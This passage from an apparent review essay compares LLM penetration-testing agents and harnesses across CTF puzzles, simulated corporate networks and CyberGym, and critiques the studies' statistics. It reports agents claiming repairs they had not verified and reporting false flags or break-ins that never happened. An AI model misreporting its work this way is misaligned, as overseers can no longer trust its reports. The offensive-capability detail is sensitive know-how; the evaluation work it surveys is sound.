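D-CIPHER, which the Kali Linux study extended, is one of the best-known of these systems. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) used it to test how temperature, a token limit and top-p, which restricts the model to its most likely next words, affect success on 50 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench. With the default settings, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 puzzles and GPT-4.1 solved 20.

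Claude's best result, 38 solved, came at a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 1.0 and a limit of 4,096 tokens. With top-p between 0.25 and 0.85, it solved about 32 to 34. Shao and colleagues conclude that high temperature and top-p help strong models explore. But the best values are also D-CIPHER's defaults, so the peaks for all three settings appear to come from the same 50 attempts. A few lucky successes in those attempts would have raised all three peaks.

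GPT-4.1 solved only one more puzzle at its best temperature or top-p setting. It solved ten fewer when the token limit was doubled to 8,192, a drop that looks too large to be luck. In the joint exercise, a higher temperature lowered one model's success, so there is no sign that any one setting suits every agent.

The study doesn't show whether dividing the work helps, because it has no single-agent comparison. A language model read D-CIPHER's unsuccessful runs and assigned causes to them. Lack of specialist knowledge was the most common of the causes it assigned, and wrongly delegated tasks were among the rarest. However, the model could have mistaken a poor choice by the planner for a lack of knowledge.

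Peng and colleagues compared single agents with groups. They ran 13 penetration-testing frameworks twice on each of 22 web puzzles, all with the model DeepSeek v3.2. Each success earned two, three or five points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 130. CTFSOLVER, which uses several agents, came first with 88. But three of the top six frameworks worked as single agents. Two of those had extra agents that the main one never called, so a framework labelled as multi-agent can run as a single agent.

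They also tested two ordinary coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with a short prompt and general tools such as a terminal. Kimi CLI scored 72 and Claude Code 69, both higher than nine of the 13 specialised frameworks. Two of the frameworks were built on these agents and allow a closer comparison. Tinyctfer, built on Claude Code, scored 68, one point less than the plain version. XBow-Competition, built on Kimi CLI, scored 77, five points more than the plain version, which is the value of one successful attempt at a hard puzzle.

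In CTFSOLVER, one agent explores the website and suggests lines of attack, and several identical agents then pursue them in parallel until one succeeds. Peng and colleagues say this is closer to several independent agents than to a team. Some of CTFSOLVER's lead may therefore come from having more tries, as with pass@k. To test this, researchers would have to give a single agent the same total budget, spread over repeated attempts.

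Plain designs did well on easier puzzles long before this. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev et al., December 2024) reported high scores for a plain agent on InterCode-CTF, but those scores are little evidence of how well such an agent would carry out long attacks on several machines.

The best design also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, XBow-Competition rose from 77 to 99 points and CTFSOLVER from 88 to 106. XBow-Competition also began handing hard subtasks to its extra agent, which it had never done with DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 scored 74 in CTFSOLVER but only 55 in XBow-Competition, where a round without a tool call ends the run. On some puzzles it stopped after about 20 of the 100 allowed rounds. A message urging it to continue, like the one in Inspect, might have raised its score.

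### Memory and replanning

After reading the logs, Peng and colleagues concluded that many frameworks failed mainly because they managed memory poorly. H-Pentest summarised its history whenever it passed 6,400 tokens, and CHYing cut its history to the last ten messages. Both lost clues from early in the run, and CHYing kept repeating things it had already tried.

Giving an agent a notebook does not solve this by itself. Tinyctfer often wrote notes but read them back in only two logs, once to summarise a finished run and once when a note sent it back to an unproductive idea. SickHackShark inserted its notes into every request to the model. LuaN1ao kept one graph of its tasks and another of its findings, and had the highest score on hard puzzles, though that was only 15 points out of 40. These explanations come from logs, and nobody reran the same framework without its graphs or notes.

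Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, made changes of this kind to three agents composed of several modules. They added a shared memory, structured messages between modules, a check that a tool call is appropriate, replanning after failures, and monitoring of the network in real time. They measured the share of subtasks that each agent completed, and report these gains in percentage points:

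| Agent | Starting rate | Shared memory | Messages | Tool check | Replanning | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | 25.9% | +12.3 | +15.6 | +14.1 | +27.1 | +5.0 |
| PentestGPT | 41.2% | +13.7 | +16.2 | +12.9 | +11.0 | +5.0 |
| PenHeal | 52.1% | +4.2 | +11.8 | +6.6 | +20.3 | +5.0 |

Replanning gave the largest gain for two agents, and messages between modules did for the third. But the gains in each row add up to exactly 100 percent. Five separate tests would be very unlikely to produce that total, because memory and replanning can repair some of the same failures, so their gains would overlap. The researchers probably either added the five changes one after another, keeping the earlier ones in place, or divided the original failures among five causes. In either case, the size of a gain depends on the order in which they added the changes or assigned the failures.

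It is also surprising that all three agents finished with a perfect score, because the tasks included intercepting network traffic in real time, and every agent had failed completely at that. The figures are more useful for identifying where these agents were weak than for predicting how much shared memory or replanning would help another agent.

### Written guidance

Developers often give agents written knowledge, such as descriptions of attack types or lessons from earlier runs. Peng and colleagues removed these knowledge bases from six frameworks. Four scores rose (Cruiser's from 42 to 57, LuaN1ao's from 83 to 90, CyberStrike's from 55 to 61 and H-Pentest's by one point) and two fell (XBow-Competition's from 77 to 71 and CTFSOLVER's from 88 to 84).

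Most of these changes are small for a test in which one success on a hard puzzle is worth five points. The rise for Cruiser is larger, equal to seven more successful attempts. Peng and colleagues attribute it to example passwords in the knowledge base, which led the agent to keep guessing the wrong kinds of passwords. But Cruiser retrieved knowledge in only nine logs, so either retrieval did harm nearly every time, the passwords reached the model in some other way, or luck contributed. CTFSOLVER's loss matches a single easy puzzle with a publicly catalogued flaw, for which its knowledge base contained a tested script. Only precise, tested material of this kind helped reliably.

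*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed an earlier experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each of 15 puzzles three times at each of four levels of written guidance, for 180 runs. The guidance consisted of attack templates and lessons from previous sessions, and the tools did not change.

| Guidance | Length in tokens | Successful runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
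| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) | 20.1 minutes |
| Lessons | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) | 19.1 minutes |
| Templates | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) | 18.5 minutes |
| Everything | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) | 17.1 minutes |

Success rose at every step, but the differences were not statistically significant. The gain from all the guidance was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −6.8 to +24.6. That range includes both zero and 16.2 points, the average gain from written guidance in other fields on another benchmark. The experiment had 45 runs per condition. A standard calculation that treats runs as independent gives about 290 as the number needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 77.8 to 86.7 percent.

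More guidance sometimes made results worse. On a puzzle about timing, the agent succeeded in two of three runs with only the templates but in one of three with all the guidance, apparently because the lessons steered it towards an unsuitable technique. Three runs are too few to rely on, although the knowledge bases misled agents similarly.

Chacko and colleagues propose that guidance added little because the tools already corrected the agent. The agent's tools used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. They strictly checked the format of every request and returned structured results within seconds. An agent that learns immediately that a command was wrong, and how, has less need for instructions written in advance.

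Some results from other experiments fit this idea. In KaliBench, where models received no feedback, documentation helped greatly. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave PentestGPT the tool documentation it had been missing. PentestGPT worked through an ordinary shell, and its success on 104 web puzzles rose from 27 to 38 percent.

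Other results count against this explanation, because structured feedback can't account for them. The plain coding agents did well with hardly any guidance, although much of their feedback was raw terminal text. Several frameworks with similar general tools gained nothing from their knowledge bases. Longer prompts didn't help in the joint exercise, where agents also used ordinary shells. In the Kali study, automatically written prompts often lowered success. The content of the guidance may matter more, as the KaliBench results suggested.

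Chacko and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the agent had little room to improve because it already succeeded in 77.8 percent of runs without guidance. The proposal remains a plausible guess until someone tests the two explanations against each other. Researchers could do this by running harder puzzles with structured and with raw tool output, each with and without guidance. If the proposal is right, guidance should help more with raw output than with structured output.

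Chacko and colleagues also argue that leaving the guidance out is sensible because the full set takes 61 times as many tokens. That ratio compares only the documents, not everything else the agent read and wrote, and runs with full guidance were three minutes shorter on average. Comparing the total cost per solved puzzle would settle the question.

### Failures that better tools remove, and failures that remain

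Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs from five penetration-testing systems. In 42 percent, the agent had a correct idea but either lacked the right program or had it and used it wrongly, misread its output or didn't know enough about it. In the other 58 percent, the agent had adequate tools but managed the work badly. It forgot passwords it had found, committed too early to one line of attack, kept gathering information without acting on it, or failed to connect the stages of an attack.

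Better tools resolved a smaller share of failures on longer tasks. They resolved 68 percent of failures on web puzzles that take one to three steps, but on a simulated company network where attacks take five to ten steps, 79 percent of failures persisted regardless of tooling.

Deng and colleagues argue that most existing designs make up for weaknesses of older models, and that their advantages shrink as models improve. On the web puzzles, the five systems scored from 27 to 39 percent with GPT-4o and from 40 to 49 percent with GPT-5, so the gap between best and worst narrowed modestly, from 12 points to nine. Deng and colleagues describe a similar narrowing on a set of 13 practice machines, but this holds only without Cochise, which specialises in Windows networks. With GPT-5, Cochise took control of four machines, while the best system took control of eight.

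Their own system, PentestGPT v2, combines a layer of tools with tree search and a separate memory. The search uses a difficulty score for each line of attack:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S).

All four quantities run from 0 to 1. H is the estimated number of steps left, relative to other lines of attack. E is the strength of the evidence, C is the share of the context window in use, and S is the success rate so far. A high score makes the agent gather more information, and a low one makes it go ahead. The agent abandons a line of attack if its score stays above 0.8 after three attempts. With the strongest possible evidence (E = 1), the score can't exceed 0.7, so the agent never abandons a line of attack that it considers fully confirmed.

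Deng and colleagues added the parts one after another, using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning:

| Version | Web puzzles solved | Practice machines taken over (of 13) | Network servers taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and simple loop | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tree search as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer gave the largest gain on short web puzzles and none on the network, while search and memory helped on both. These results support dividing failures into two kinds. They also make the small gains in Voet's experiment less surprising, because a cryptography puzzle with local files gives an agent few passwords to remember and few machines to choose between.

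The order matters here too, since memory might add less without the search. The tool layer also contained documentation, retrieved knowledge and ready-made sequences of actions, so the 14 points it added can't be credited to better tools alone. The 85 percent result is the best of three runs, which averaged 83 percent.

The first row may be the most useful for judging other harnesses. With the same model and reasoning setting, four published systems solved between 50 and 61 percent of the web puzzles, and a shell with a simple loop solved 54 percent. Like the results for plain coding agents, this suggests that much of the specialised design in those four systems added little, even though a better design was possible.

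PentestGPT v2 still fails when it has no known method to follow. On the one practice machine it could not take over, it found a service with an undocumented protocol and gave up after three failed attempts. The difficulty score can't distinguish a dead end from a problem that needs a new idea. In a live competition in 2025, the system took over all eight easy and medium machines but only two of the five harder ones.

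Peng and colleagues found similar limits. When a puzzle required combining several flaws, 83.3 percent of the runs they examined stalled before completing the chain. When a puzzle involved a publicly catalogued flaw, about 57 percent of the runs identified the flaw but could not build a working exploit. A tested script can fix the second problem, as it did for CTFSOLVER, but only for flaws that are already documented.

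Eight of the 13 frameworks also reported a false flag at least once, for instance by mistaking a piece of encoded text for the real one. Switching the model to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate these errors. In a puzzle, the harness can check the flag and have the agent continue if it is wrong. A real penetration test has no flag to check, so an agent that wrongly concludes it has succeeded may stop early and report a break-in that never happened.

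## Tests on simulated networks of many machines

In 2017, attackers entered two web servers at the credit agency Equifax through a flaw that was already public. On one server they found plain-text passwords for database servers deeper in the company's network, and they copied personal data out of 48 databases. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses this breach to illustrate what single-machine hacking puzzles leave out.

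On a network, the agent has to remember which machines exist, which ones it controls, which password belongs to which account, and which machines can reach each other. A firewall may block the agent's own machine from the databases but let the web server reach them, so the agent must pass its commands, and any data it takes, through the web server. It may also find a password fifty commands before it finds the machine it opens.

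Errors also accumulate. An agent with a 95 percent chance of completing each step, and no retries, would complete 32 steps in a row about 19 percent of the time. Real agents can usually retry, but this helps only if they notice what went wrong. If an exploit fails because of a malformed command, the agent may conclude that the server is secure and never discover the machines behind it.

### A layer between the model and the commands

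Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. The agent had to copy important data out of ten of the networks and gain full control of certain machines in the other 30. The attacks relied on known kinds of flaw, and nobody defended the networks.

The researchers first tested existing systems on ten of these networks. The best was an ordinary shell with a prompt they had written with an expert at a model developer. It got data from only two networks, and only part of it. Caldera, an attack-automation program that uses no language model, also made little progress.

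In the logs, 47 to 90 percent of the shell agent's actions were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network. When it attempted something relevant, it often got the commands wrong. It also tended to control a captured machine by repeating the original exploit for every command, which is unreliable, especially when the agent has to go through several machines. In one run, 108 commands filled the conversation with 54,000 tokens, including over 30,000 characters of file paths from a single command.

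Incalmo, which Singer and colleagues built in response, is an abstraction layer, or software that turns the model's high-level requests into low-level commands. The model can request five actions: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information, and copying data out. It writes these requests as short Python functions, so it can, for example, scan every network it has found in a loop. Conventional programs then carry out the requests. If the request is to move to another machine, the program looks up that machine's known flaws, picks a matching exploit from a library and runs it.

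The layer also stores most of what the model would otherwise have to remember. It keeps a database of machines and what the agent has learned about them, which the model queries as needed. A second service uses the database to work out possible routes to a target, and a third maintains the connections to captured machines.

With Claude Sonnet 4 and five attempts per network, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks and the shell agent on three. The criterion was lenient, since an agent succeeded if it obtained at least one important file or machine in any attempt. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks, and it obtained every target on nine networks when all attempts are combined. The shell agent obtained at most 24 percent of the targets on any network. Successful Incalmo attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

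The three networks where Incalmo failed required scans from both inside and outside, and the model didn't seem to account for the possibility that the two could give different results. On other networks, it stopped after its first success, although it could have queried the layer for more routes.

### Whether the layer matters more than the model

Singer and colleagues then ran ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on ten of the networks. With Incalmo, each model succeeded on six to nine of them. The smaller models with Incalmo together succeeded on nine, whereas larger models with only a shell succeeded on two. On the network modelled on Equifax, Claude Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo copied every database, while the larger Sonnet 4 with a shell got one file. The researchers concluded that the right abstractions matter more than model size in this field.

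That is a fair description for these models and networks, but the layer supplied working exploits as well as abstractions. The comparison is therefore between a small model that has exploits and a large one that must find or write its own. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study's first edition that the developers made some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, and that attacks on real networks would require new ones. A fairer test of abstraction would give the shell agent the same exploits, packaged as ready-to-run programs.

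In one ablation, Singer and colleagues replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 predefined low-level actions, including ready-made exploits. None of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks, so having the exploits was not enough. But the models could use only those 19 actions, and some of the failures may have come from having less freedom than the plain shell agents.

Another version kept the high-level tasks but stopped the model from querying the database and the route-finder. It succeeded on one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. The tasks therefore seem to matter more than direct access to these services, although the programs behind the tasks still used both.

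The researchers also replaced those programs with instances of Claude Sonnet 3.5, each limited to ten rounds per task. The system failed on all three networks they tried when they replaced all five programs, but succeeded on all three when they replaced only the program for moving between machines. An attack could apparently succeed with one unreliable part but not with five, although ten rounds is a tight limit and a longer one might have changed the result.

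### Newer models with a shell alone

Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and Anthropic has repeated part of the experiment with the slightly newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the company's announcement, quoted in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026), Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on "a minority of the networks" without the custom toolkit. On the Equifax simulation, it needed only a shell and a standard Kali Linux machine.

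Anthropic compared the logs of that success with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 4.5 scanned the network, identified the application on the web server and wrote a working exploit for its well-known flaw without looking anything up. Given only a shell, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine for passwords, concluded that it was in a "highly restricted environment" and stopped without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, the same model took data from all 48 databases.

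Anthropic qualifies this result by reporting that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only two of five attempts on this network and made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks without the toolkit. The flaw dates from 2017 and has been written about widely, so a model is unusually likely to have memorized it. It is also unclear how much data Sonnet 4.5 took. According to the announcement, it took all the simulated personal information, but the log comparison lists "2+ database files" for it and 48 for the older model with Incalmo. The announcement and the log comparison may describe different runs.

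Sonnet 4.5 also reached the databases by sending each command through the original exploit, the method that Singer and colleagues had called brittle. It worked in this attack, which has few stages, but it could fail on a deeper network. That might explain some of the five networks where the model made no progress.

### Cochise, a harness of 630 lines

Incalmo's core has about 4,900 lines of code. Cochise, a harness that Happe and Cito published in 2026, has 630 lines and no exploit library. Its agent acts on the network only by running commands over SSH on a Kali Linux machine in that network.

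A planner keeps a nested to-do list, selects the next job and starts an executor to carry it out. The executor runs commands until it judges the job finished or reaches its limit. It then reports back and shuts down, and its conversation is discarded. The planner and executor can both record findings and captured accounts in a shared store. Using a new executor for each job keeps each conversation short during hours of work and prevents one executor's confusion from carrying over to the next. However, any detail missing from both the report and the store is lost.

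The target was the Game of Active Directory, the set of five Windows servers described earlier, divided into three domains (groups of accounts and machines under common administration). Happe and Cito gave the agent a machine inside the network from the start, so it did not have to break in. With either Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 4.7, the agent took over at least one domain in every run and all three in three runs out of five. Gemini cost $1.75 an hour on average and Opus $21.35, about twelve times as much. Per captured account, Opus cost only about seven times as much, because it worked faster.

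These results are a high standard for elaborate designs to beat, but they provide little evidence about whether Cochise's own planner is necessary. In pilot runs, Happe and Cito tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness made for programming tasks, on the same network. It managed an initial break-in but got no further. They caution that this is an observation about one pairing of harness and model at one time, not about minimal harnesses in general. They also expect tasks to require less harness as models improve. Measuring what the planner adds would require several runs of the same model in both harnesses.

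Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, presented an earlier version of Cochise as the first fully autonomous system driven by language models to take over accounts on this test network. It already combined a task list with an executor that ran commands over SSH, but had only begun to explore moving from machine to machine. A year later, they wrote that the network had become so easy that it left little room to measure further progress, and called the improvement in ordinary models between the two papers "especially concerning". The network is also flat, with no separate segments for the agent to cross, so it omits much of what made Singer and colleagues' networks hard.

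### The UK institute's ranges and larger budgets

UK AISI's main range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines split into four segments. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The agent can connect to the network at the start but has no passwords, according to the news site The Decoder.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test did not measure its skill with industrial equipment.

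A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. An increase from three successes to six in ten attempts could easily be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before.

The range results show that models completed long attacks, but neither post describes the harness used, so readers can't tell how much it contributed. AISI says that it used a simple harness for its separate suite of short tasks, and that this lowered the scores there.

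Part of the success comes from very large token budgets. AISI allowed each range attempt up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit per puzzle in the joint testing exercise. Gains from extra tokens flattened out before 1 million in that exercise, but it used two weaker models on short puzzles. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have kept improving with a larger budget.

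AISI also found that larger token budgets helped both older and newer models on its private security tasks, but that newer models made better use of them. The AI security company Irregular obtained similar results by varying the number of rounds instead of tokens. According to The Decoder, AISI found that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by testing an exploit, and hardly at all when feedback is missing or late.

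AISI draws its charts on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step along the axis multiplies the token budget by ten. A straight line on such a chart is called a log-linear gain. It means that going from 10 to 100 million tokens improves performance as much as going from 1 to 10 million did. An agent can therefore keep improving with no limit in sight, but each equal gain takes ten times as many extra tokens as the one before.

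The cost of a run depends heavily on the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts a full run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download and run the last two. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI adds that these curves don't show whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't sustain a long plan.

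None of AISI's ranges had active defenders, and AISI did not penalize agents for setting off alarms, so a run that succeeded after thousands of easily detected attempts counted the same as a stealthy one.

### Decoys, hints and some defences

*AgentCyberRange* (the benchmark whose agents could install their own programs) includes some of these missing obstacles. Its eight simulated networks contain 156 machines, of which 43 belong to an attack route and 113 are decoys. Some networks run antivirus software, restart machines periodically to cut off the agent's access, or use a defending AI agent that reacts to suspicious activity.

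The researchers, from Fudan University, tested six combinations of model and harness, running every test three times. Each agent had up to 500 steps and two hours per network, and began with only the address of the entry point.

| Model and harness | Average over three runs | At least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 15.0% | 22.0% |
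| Qwen 3.7 Max, Qwen Code | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, Claude Code | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6, Kimi Code | 5.7% | 12.2% |

These figures are shares of individual targets, not of whole networks taken over. The paper labels both columns "Pass@3", but only the right-hand one matches the term's usual meaning. The Opus results leave out 12 runs in which the model refused to continue for safety reasons.

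GPT-5.5's lead can't be credited to the model alone, because no model ran in two harnesses. The three models that shared Claude Code scored within four percentage points of each other, and a single agent's results varied a lot from run to run. An existing tool is sometimes the worse choice for a strong model. On one network, GPT-5.5 attacked a vulnerable service with a ready-made exploitation program and failed, but in another run it wrote its own exploit and took over the machine.

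All six agents had a large set of security programs and short instructions for using them, but they relied mostly on Python and curl, a general program for fetching web pages. In the benchmark's separate tests on web applications, only GPT-5.5 visibly used a specialised program for finding hidden pages, which may have contributed to its lead there. Finding the right page was a large part of the difficulty, since telling agents which pages had flaws raised their success rate by up to 21.8 percentage points.

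Hints had a more mixed effect on the networks. A map of the machines gave several agents little benefit. Having both the map and details of specific weaknesses raised GPT-5.5's success rate to 46.3 percent of the targets. Agents spent many steps on decoys and failed to follow up on what they had gained. In one case, they took over an internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that would have led to the company's source code and from there to another machine.

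The researchers tested PentestGPT v2 on the cases that all six agents had failed. Its tree search and memory had raised its scores in Deng and colleagues' experiments, but it failed these cases too, for much the same reasons. The researchers conclude that specialised design does not substantially overcome the main bottlenecks. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because they tested PentestGPT v2 only on cases that every other agent had failed. It might have done better or worse than the others on the remaining targets.

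The defences did not reliably stop the agents. When antivirus software deleted an agent's file, the agent could alter the file and quickly regain access. But agents repeatedly triggered honeypots (fake services set up to expose intruders) and left warnings in the logs, which might have given human defenders enough time to respond.

### Whether specialised harnesses will fade

Happe and Cito observe that, over several years of research, simpler harnesses with more capable models have replaced complicated early ones. They ask whether harnesses designed for penetration testing only compensate for weak models. If so, work on them gives a temporary advantage.

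The Equifax simulation is the clearest evidence for this view. Sonnet 3.5 made progress only with Incalmo, while Sonnet 4.5 sometimes managed without it. Most of what the newer model had gained was the ability to recognise a flaw and produce a working exploit, which Incalmo used to supply. The good scores of plain coding agents on web puzzles, reported earlier, also support this view.

The evidence that newer models no longer need these tools is incomplete. Sonnet 4.5 still made no progress on most of Anthropic's networks without the toolkit. The later models that completed AISI's ranges ran on different networks, in a harness the institute did not describe. Nobody has published a direct test of 2026 models on all 40 of Singer and colleagues' networks with and without Incalmo. Such a test might show that strong models gain nothing from Incalmo, or that it makes them faster and more reliable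 even where they can succeed without it.

Lower cost is one reason to expect some of the advantage to last. A conventional program can scan a network or look up an exploit without a model having to write every command and read all the output. Incalmo's most expensive run used 5.75 million input tokens, far below the 100 million that AISI allowed. The networks and goals differ too much for a direct comparison, but such savings would matter to an operator who tests the same network every week.

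Happe and Cito also point to people who can't or won't use the most capable models, because their data must stay on their own computers or they want to avoid depending on a foreign provider. Incalmo helped small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5, but these are closed models, available only through their developers' services. Singer and colleagues also tried freely downloadable models but got no meaningful results. Newer downloadable models might make better use of a layer, but the best of them may not need it for long, since AISI estimates that they trail the leading closed models by only four to seven months on security tasks. Models small enough for modest hardware could need help for longer.

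A harness's logging and safety features are useful even when the model is strong. Cochise labels each call to the model with its purpose, such as revising the plan, so researchers can calculate how much of the budget went on replanning. A harness can also record every command and block it or ask a person before running it. Cochise keeps its code and logs out of the agent's reach, but the agent can still run any command on its machine inside the test network. Incalmo's five tasks confine the model more tightly, but they also exclude any attack that its developers did not foresee.

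A general-purpose harness could provide most of this logging and control, so they are a reason to keep a harness, but only partly a reason to keep one built for penetration testing. The stored attack knowledge and step-by-step guidance will probably stop being useful first, at least for the strongest models. But Sonnet 4.5 could not handle five of the networks with a shell, so it is too early to call them obsolete until someone has tested newer models on those networks.

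## Tests on finding, exploiting and patching flaws in real software

In the network tests, agents mostly broke in through known kinds of flaw. In tests on real software, the agent first has to find a flaw in the source code, then prove that it exists and, in some tests, repair it. The harness can make a large difference. In one comparison using the same model, the best harness solved twice as many tasks as another for about a sixth of the cost.

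### Reading code, running it and checking the result

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 flaws that Google's automatic testing service found in 188 open-source projects. All are in C or C++ programs, and most are memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data. In the main task, the agent receives the source code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw.

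The median codebase has about 387,000 lines, so the agent has to search for a name and read only the lines around it. It then needs the right compiler and libraries to build a working copy of the program, which it can try inputs on. When an input fails, a debugger can show how far the program got and which check rejected the input.

In one successful attempt, GPT-4.1 searched for the image-reading function named in the description, read how it handled the file format and found a sample image. The container lacked a program for viewing raw bytes, so the agent installed one. The first malformed image it made had no effect, but a slightly altered version crashed the software being tested.

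Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, built an early harness called Naptime in 2024. It gave a model a code browser, a debugger, Python and a tool for submitting results that the harness could verify. Google developed Naptime into Big Sleep, which found a previously unknown memory error in the database program SQLite later that year. The models are long out of date, but current harnesses give agents much the same abilities.

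The harness also needs a checker, a program that checks whether an attempt worked. CyberGym uses sanitizers, tests that the compiler builds into a program so that it stops with an error report when it misuses memory. An input succeeds if it crashes the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one.

An attacker whose agent usually fails can have it try many inputs and see at once, from the crashes, which ones worked. A defender can use a crash to tell a real flaw from a false alarm, then rerun the input after a repair to see whether the program still crashes.

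Defenders need to check more than whether a patch stops the crash, because deleting the faulty feature would also stop it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same research group, had agents find a flaw, prove it and repair it. The checker confirmed that the agent's input crashed the original program, that the repair stopped the crash, and that the project's own tests, which the agents could not edit, still passed.

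Even a repair that passes may be incomplete. A small fraction of the agents' patches added a guard where the program crashed but left the underlying defect in place. Human developers make similar mistakes, and Wang and colleagues found 18 historical patches that had not fully fixed the flaw. A checker is still needed even when agents report success, since Shi and colleagues saw agents claim successful repairs they had not verified.

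After causing a crash, an attacker still has to turn the flaw into control over the program, so a high CyberGym score doesn't show how often an agent could carry out a complete attack. *ExploitGym* tests whether models can gain that control, and they succeeded in some cases even with widely used defences switched on.

### How scores on CyberGym rose

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses, with limits that kept the average cost at about $2 per task. OpenHands and OpenAI's Codex are general coding harnesses, while EnIGMA and the Cybench agent came from research on security puzzles. All four had similar success rates, but they tended to solve different tasks. At least one of the four succeeded on 18.4 percent of the tasks, nearly double the best rate for a single harness.

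The researchers concluded that the harnesses complement one another. But part of the gain may come from extra tries, as with CTFSOLVER's parallel agents.

The model and its settings had larger effects. In OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9 percent of the tasks, the best result without extended reasoning. On a subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 solved 7.7 percent with minimal reasoning and 22.0 percent with high reasoning.

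Those scores are now far out of date. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1 percent in April 2026, and several companies have since claimed more than 90 percent. depthfirst has some interest in declaring the benchmark finished, because it sells an automated security system and is developing its own evaluations, but its reasons are sensible. Some of the remaining failures come from mismatched descriptions or faulty checks, and a difference between 90 and 95 percent may only reflect tuning to the benchmark.

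depthfirst's earlier *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* made a much-quoted claim about harnesses, reporting a 90 percent improvement on CyberGym, from about 28 to about 53 percent of tasks solved. The 28 percent was Anthropic's result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas depthfirst used GPT-5, left out about 130 tasks in a less convenient format, and designed its system for this benchmark. depthfirst acknowledges in a footnote that its result isn't directly comparable with those of more general agents.

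The company's progress with GPT-5 on 50 development tasks, from 30 percent to about 51 percent, is a fairer measure of the harness. The biggest gain, to almost 38 percent, came mainly from telling the agent that a correct input would crash the program under test. Without that information, the agent often decided that the test setup was broken and gave up.

Letting the agent insert debugging messages into the program and rebuild it raised the success rate to about 41 percent. The agent often didn't use this ability, so depthfirst gave the debugging to a separate agent, which raised the rate to 48 percent. Helpers for small subtasks accounted for the rest of the gain. These are a vendor's figures from tasks it also used for tuning, and with 50 tasks, each success changes the rate by two percentage points. Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported 50 percent for its next model, Claude Opus 4.5.

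### One model in three harnesses

*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, October 2026) examines cost more clearly by running four harnesses once on each of the same ten CyberGym tasks, with a two-hour limit per task. Cybench, EnIGMA and OpenCode, a general coding harness, all used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Codex used GPT-5.5, so its results also reflect a different model.

The agents received the source code, the point where the program reads its input and brief guidance on the input's format, but no description of the flaw. Lu and Chen counted any abnormal exit of the flawed program as a success, even if the agent had found a different flaw from the recorded one. The stricter count in the table also requires the same input to run normally on the repaired version.

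| Harness | Solved | Solved, stricter count | Total cost | Cost per solved task | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10 of 10 | 8 | $8.58 | $0.86 | 1.9 hours |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 8 of 10 | 5 | $21.43 | $2.68 | 3.6 hours |
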